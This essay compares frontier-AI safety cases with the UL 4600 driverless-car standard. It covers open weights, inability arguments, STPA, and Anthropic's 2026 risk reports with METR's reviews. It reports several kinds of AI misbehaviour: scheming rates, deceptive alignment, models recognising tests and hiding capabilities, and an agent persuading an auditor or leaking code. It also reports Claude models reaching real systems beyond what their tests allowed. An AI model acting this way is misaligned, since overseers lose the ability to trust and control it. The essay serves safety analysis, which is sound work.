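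This division of work becomes much harder once a developer publishes a model's *weights*, the numbers produced by training that determine its behaviour. Anyone can then download the model, run it without the developer's filters, reviewers or account controls, and train it further. Bloomfield and Rushby cite evidence that such fine-tuning can unintentionally compromise a model's protections. The developer can't see conversations with these copies, so it has no direct data for safety performance indicators. Cruise updated 950 cars over the air after the pedestrian dragging, but a model's developer can't force an update onto other people's computers.

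Under UL 4600's logic, a developer that publishes a model's weights couldn't rely much on a usage policy, because it can't enforce one. It would have to argue before release that the risk is acceptable even if users remove the safeguards. That should be easy for the sleeping-pill answer, since the leaflet is already public. It would be much harder for dangerous information that people can't otherwise find or assemble.

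When a second company alters a general-purpose model and sells the result, that company should make the safety case for its product, because it knows the application and chose the changes. In that case, the original developer can fairly object that it can't be responsible for everything others do with a general tool. But it should still have to justify its choice to publish the weights, because it could foresee that some people would remove the protections.

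UL 4600 doesn't settle how to divide responsibility this way. It assumes that somebody looks after the item from design to retirement, and it leaves liability to the law. If someone runs a published model at home, there is no second company to write a safety case, so the developer's argument for publishing the weights has to cover that use too.

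## Safety cases for the most capable AI models

Most safety cases for general-purpose AI concern *frontier* models, the most capable of their time. The people who write them start from the worst disasters a model could help cause, such as an attack with a biological weapon, and argue that the risk is low enough. They rarely start from an incident like the sleeping-pill poisoning.

### The inability argument

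*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches an early safety case for an imaginary language model. Anyone with a free online account can use the model for any purpose, and an AI assistant flags suspected breaches of the usage policy to a member of staff. Unlike UL 4600, the sketch includes a numerical limit on risk. The model must have less than one chance in ten million per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people.

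No developer could confirm this by watching the model in use. By the statistical rule that applies to accident-free driving, the model would have to run for about 30 million years without such an event to support the claim with 95% confidence. Buhl and colleagues instead use an *inability argument*, which holds that the model isn't capable enough to cause serious harm even if it attempts to. The argument goes roughly like this:

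- Experts work out how a model could cause a catastrophe and set *red lines*, which are capabilities that it must not have.
- The developer and outside testers check that the model hasn't crossed any of them.
- The developer adds a margin for improvements after release. The margin covers a year's expected progress in prompting and in the software tools around the model, as well as some further training.
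- When improvements use up the margin, the developer prepares a new safety case.

This scope covers more than malfunctions, because in the inability argument the capability itself is the hazard, even when the model works as its developer intended.

The scope is also much narrower than UL 4600's, because only catastrophes count. If every such event killed exactly 1,000 people, a model right at the limit would cause an average of

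1,000 × (1 / 10,000,000) = 0.0001 deaths a year,

or one every 10,000 years. Another model could contribute to 300 separate deaths a year and still meet the objective, since no single event would kill 1,000 people. Under UL 4600, each of those deaths would be a loss. Buhl and colleagues chose catastrophes because companies' safety policies already concentrated on them, and they accept that safety cases could cover other risks. They also present the sketch only as an illustration, without claiming that such a case would be sufficient.

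### Reasons for starting from capabilities

An inability argument can cover causes of harm that nobody has listed. If a model can't help anyone build a weapon, its developer doesn't have to predict who might ask, how they might word the request or whether the model might act against its instructions. Similarly, a press too weak to crush a hand would be safe whatever made the ram move.

Developers can also test capabilities before release, when they know little about how people will use the model. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that many harms emerge only after other companies have built a model into their products. A general-purpose model has no fixed application to analyse, but it brings its capabilities to every product.

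The argument no longer holds once the model has the capability. In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, the second *International AI Safety Report*). Those companies then had to rely on the safeguards, so they also had to consider who might get around them and how.

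A test can also miss a capability. Ziosi and colleagues note that testers may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than its users will have. Bengio and colleagues add that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which could hide dangerous capabilities.

Even an accurate test measures what a model can do, not how much harm will follow. The harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the capability and what other help they have. For comparison, Ziosi and colleagues cite an American aviation limit under which failures that prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours, but a capability threshold gives no such rate.

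### The critique from safety engineering

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), three researchers at the University of York, argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the people writing these safety cases have taken the name from safety engineering but too little of the method. They object most to the focus on the moment of release. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and testing it by throwing a bird into it provides only part of the evidence. In their view, developers of AI models too often argue that a model is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong with it.

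A developer's options depend on when it finds a problem. Early on, it can remove material about weapons from the training data. Just before release, it has to add filters, restrict access, or delay a model that has already cost a great deal to train. Buhl and colleagues mentioned safety cases that begin before development and continue through a system's life, but used release as their main example.

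Feakins and colleagues also find too little hazard analysis. If a developer gives a model a badly specified goal, safety engineers would call that a hazard. But if only catastrophes count, it is unclear whether the goal becomes a hazard when the expected damage reaches billions of dollars or when a certain number of deaths is foreseeable. A safety case that covers only catastrophes can also leave out *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which may cause psychological harm long before it causes a catastrophe.

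Some researchers see a possible parallel between the levels in AI developers' safety policies and the safety integrity levels (SILs) of IEC 61508. But a SIL sets how reliably a safeguard must work, whereas the AI levels mainly specify which capabilities need safeguards. The difference is large in practice. If a filter receives 10,000 dangerous requests a year and misses 1 in 200, it lets through 50 a year, or about 0.006 an hour. If the filter is loosely compared to the guard on an industrial press, that is almost 600 times the highest failure rate allowed by SIL 1, the least strict level.

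### A case study with two dangers

Feakins and colleagues offer their own example, drawn as a diagram of goals and supporting evidence. Its main structure is:

- Goal: the AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact.
  - The developer controls the danger from the model's capabilities relating to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.
  - The developer controls the danger of *deceptive alignment*, in which a model appears to share its developer's goals during training and testing but has different ones.

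For both dangers, the developer has to show what it does during development, at deployment and afterwards. This improves on a case that consists mainly of tests before release.

They also explain how a developer could reduce the weapons risk in steps. The training data contain information relevant to weapons, and the dataset is too large to remove all of it. The developer therefore trains the model on human ratings of its answers so that it refuses dangerous requests. Because this training is imperfect, the developer adds *deliberative alignment*, which trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. Someone at the company then has to accept the remaining risk in writing.

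That remaining risk can be substantial. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research in which deliberative alignment reduced *scheming* from over 10% to under 1%. Scheming means covertly working towards goals that the developer did not intend. At a rate of 0.5%, a model that carried out a million similar tasks would still scheme in 5,000 of them.

The example shares some of the weaknesses that Feakins and colleagues criticise in other safety cases. Its top goal covers only catastrophes. They mention that training on human ratings may increase sycophancy and that the company might accept this, but under this top goal nobody has a reason to record the resulting harm. They also took both dangers from earlier sketches, although they make clear that there are many others. And they call CBRN capabilities a "hazardous event", which they define as an event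 that can cause harm. A capability is a hazard, meaning a source of harm. The event would be a person using the model's help to make a weapon, and describing it that way would prompt the developer to ask who might do this and what could stop them.

Extinction raises a further difficulty because its severity seems infinite, and even a negligible probability multiplied by infinity gives an infinite risk. Feakins and colleagues suggest the British principle of reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a company stop adding precautions when the cost of more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But no cost is disproportionate if the harm is infinite, so the developer still needs to put a finite value on the harm or set a limit on its probability, as Buhl and colleagues did.

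### Looking for hazards with STPA

A developer who accepts this criticism needs a method for finding hazards, such as *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA). Nancy Leveson, the critic of safety cases, co-wrote its handbook. STPA treats harm as a result of inadequate control, meaning that some person or device should have kept a process within safe limits but didn't. It defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions, so a hazard can exist even when no component has failed.

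Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied the method to an imaginary AI company. Its staff use an AI agent for research without knowing whether they can trust it, and the danger is that the agent will leak confidential code. The analysis has four stages:

- List the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. Mylius lists six losses and draws on a set of 18 hazards, then follows one of each: the loss of confidential work, and an agent that sends data outside the company.
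- Map who or what controls each part of the system, and what information they receive in return.
- For each control action, ask whether harm could result if someone fails to take it, takes it in the wrong circumstances, takes it at the wrong time or continues it for the wrong length of time.
- Work out why each of these might happen.

The third stage makes the search systematic. Mylius numbers at least 24 control actions, and four questions about each make 96 questions. Mylius then follows four of the unsafe actions to possible causes:

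| Control action | What goes wrong | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Staff shut the agent down | They do it too late | Managers want urgent research finished, and security staff lack the authority to insist |
| Software clears the agent's memory between tasks | Some information remains | The software has a bug, and nobody checks that the memory is clear |
| A human auditor examines suspicious work | The auditor approves harmful work | The agent has persuaded the auditor, and nobody makes a second check |
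| The agent uses company files | It stores information there that should have been cleared | Designers assumed that it would use the files only for its work |

Only the memory bug is a malfunction in the ordinary sense. A test of the model's capabilities would probably not reveal that the security staff have little authority, because that is a problem with the company.

Mylius compared the STPA results with an existing sketch of a safety case for the same scenario that was not meant to be exhaustive. The study therefore doesn't show that STPA finds more hazards than other careful methods, and Mylius doesn't claim that it does. A better test would be to give the same system to several teams using different methods and compare their lists. The study also covers only the period when the agent is in use, and it doesn't estimate how likely any of the causes is.

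Mylius took the hazards from an earlier analysis, so the study tests whether STPA can trace the causes of a known hazard, but not whether it can find an unknown one. All six losses also fall on the company, such as damage to its finances or reputation. The list leaves out harm to other people, such as the poisoning of an acquaintance, although Mylius says a full analysis could include other people's losses.

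Developers may object to the work involved. Mylius points to a trial at Google, where two engineers spent five months part-time applying STPA to the reliability of its services. Fixing the defects they found would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Mylius also accepts a central reason for starting from catastrophes, agreeing that a developer that has already identified hazards that could do especially great damage should work on those before attempting full coverage.

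### How developers identify hazards now

Mylius found that companies' safety policies described workshops, expert forecasts and internal discussions, but no systematic method. In their April 2026 review, Ziosi and colleagues found that many developers still focus on a model's capabilities and on tendencies such as undermining safeguards. They pay less systematic attention to the tools the model can use, who has access to it and where it operates. Most organisations also don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their models.

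The usual aids for identifying hazards have limits. Engineers developed several established methods with clearly bounded, predictable systems in mind. Published lists of AI risks can prompt a team to consider more dangers, but they may also make its analysis look complete when it isn't, as UL 4600's prompts can. Databases of past incidents rely largely on voluntary reports, so they over-represent events that attracted attention, and they can't include kinds of accident that haven't happened yet.

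Ziosi and colleagues class the neglect of tools and deployment as a shortcoming in implementation, meaning developers could do better using existing knowledge. They consider complex interactions and unknown risks a harder problem because existing techniques capture them poorly.

They also warn about *marginal risk*, the additional risk compared with a baseline, such as a company's previous model or a competitor's. If each new model carries 5% more risk than the last, the risk doubles after about 14 models, even though no single comparison looks alarming. UL 4600 avoids this problem by requiring an argument about the risk of the whole item.

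### Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published some of the most detailed arguments of this kind. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025), concluded that the risk of the company's models contributing to a later catastrophe through misaligned actions was very low but not fully negligible. A much longer report, published in August 2026, concentrates on three dangers: misalignment in high-stakes settings, AI that automates research and development, and chemical and biological weapons.

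Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks the argument about misalignment into eight claims. Shortened, they are:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong capabilities that they conceal.
2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
3. Unknown, severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from unknown, severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is low.
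5. Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from known misalignment or from the kind that appears only in certain contexts.
6. They are somewhat likely to prevent one from unknown, general misalignment.
7. The analysis of possible threats is sufficient.
8. The risk that someone has deliberately made a model misaligned is low.

This is closer to a safety case under UL 4600 than Buhl and colleagues' sketch is. Anthropic considers how it trained the models and how its own staff use them, which partly addresses the complaint about focusing on release. It also lists reasons the conclusion could be wrong, such as models having hidden capabilities or recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes. But like the sketch, it covers only catastrophes.

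Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" in February to "low" in August. It also rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Models now score so highly on the company's best tests of research tasks that the tests no longer distinguish well between them, so the results can't support a claim that the models lack the ability to do such tasks.

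### METR's reviews

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

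The reviewers thus relied mainly on a form of the inability argument, although most of Anthropic's eight claims concern misalignment and safeguards. The reviewers' agreement may therefore not hold for the model's successors, which could have the same safeguards and the same chance of being misaligned but enough additional capability to make the risk unacceptable.

The models are also improving quickly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that they are getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. If improvements after release sped up equally, a margin meant to cover one year's progress at the old rate would last six months. METR's November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again supports the low rating for catastrophic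 risk, but METR thinks the July models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### What a UL 4600 assessor would ask

An assessor who normally examines driverless cars would probably start with the scope. The documents differ from UL 4600 mainly in which harms they count:

| Document | Harm that counts | Source of harm | Stages of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buhl and colleagues' sketch | Events that kill 1,000 or more people | Dangerous capabilities | Release, with a margin for later improvements |
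| Feakins and colleagues' case study | Catastrophic impact | Weapons capabilities and deceptive alignment | Development, deployment and afterwards |
| Mylius's STPA study | Loss of the company's confidential work | An agent that leaks data | Use within the company |
| Anthropic's August 2026 report | Catastrophes | Misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons | Training, internal use and public use |
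| UL 4600 | Any substantive adverse outcome | Any | From design data to retirement |

The assessor would ask how the developer found its hazards. Claim 7 in Anthropic's report comes closest to explaining this, but it gets only about two of the report's 186 pages, while Claim 3 gets about twelve. The assessor would also ask for a hazard log that includes harms such as a poisoning aided by accurate information from the model, or a sycophantic model encouraging a user's delusions. Anthropic may deal with such harms elsewhere, but its ratings of catastrophic risk don't include them, and nobody can add up the risk of the whole item without them.

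**How large is the remaining risk?** Invented numbers show how much the wording of Claims 3 and 6 could leave open. Suppose "very unlikely" means a 2% chance in a given year that a model has unknown, general misalignment, and "somewhat likely" means that safeguards would prevent a resulting catastrophe 60% of the time. The two claims then leave

0.02 × 0.40 = 0.008, or 0.8%.

The model would still have to be capable of causing a catastrophe and attempt to cause one. The chance of both would have to be less than 1 in 80,000 to meet Buhl and colleagues' limit. So an assessor would examine the evidence about capabilities especially closely, as METR did.

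Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify. UL 4600 uses safety performance indicators to show when a claim is false, and one might have helped Anthropic. The company has filters that should stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but for eleven months they did not run on conversations with contractors. The Next Web reported the number of conversations in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A daily count of conversations that bypassed the filters, with a threshold of zero, could have revealed the gap immediately. But the count would have had to include contractors' conversations, which its designers might also have forgotten.

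Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems in four incidents during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One incident happened in January 2026, and Anthropic didn't find it until August. A safety case that starts at release would not cover these tests. Under UL 4600, the assessor could ask for evidence that the test environment was isolated, just as a robotaxi developer needs evidence that a test course is closed to the public.

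**Who checks the argument, and what can they see?** Jurkovic and colleagues based their October review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication but removed nothing. METR had much more access for the November assessment, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could help other developers progress faster. A UL 4600 assessor should see the evidence behind the whole safety case but needn't publish any findings. METR published its doubts, so outsiders know more about the weaknesses in Anthropic's argument than they usually do about those in a robotaxi's safety case.
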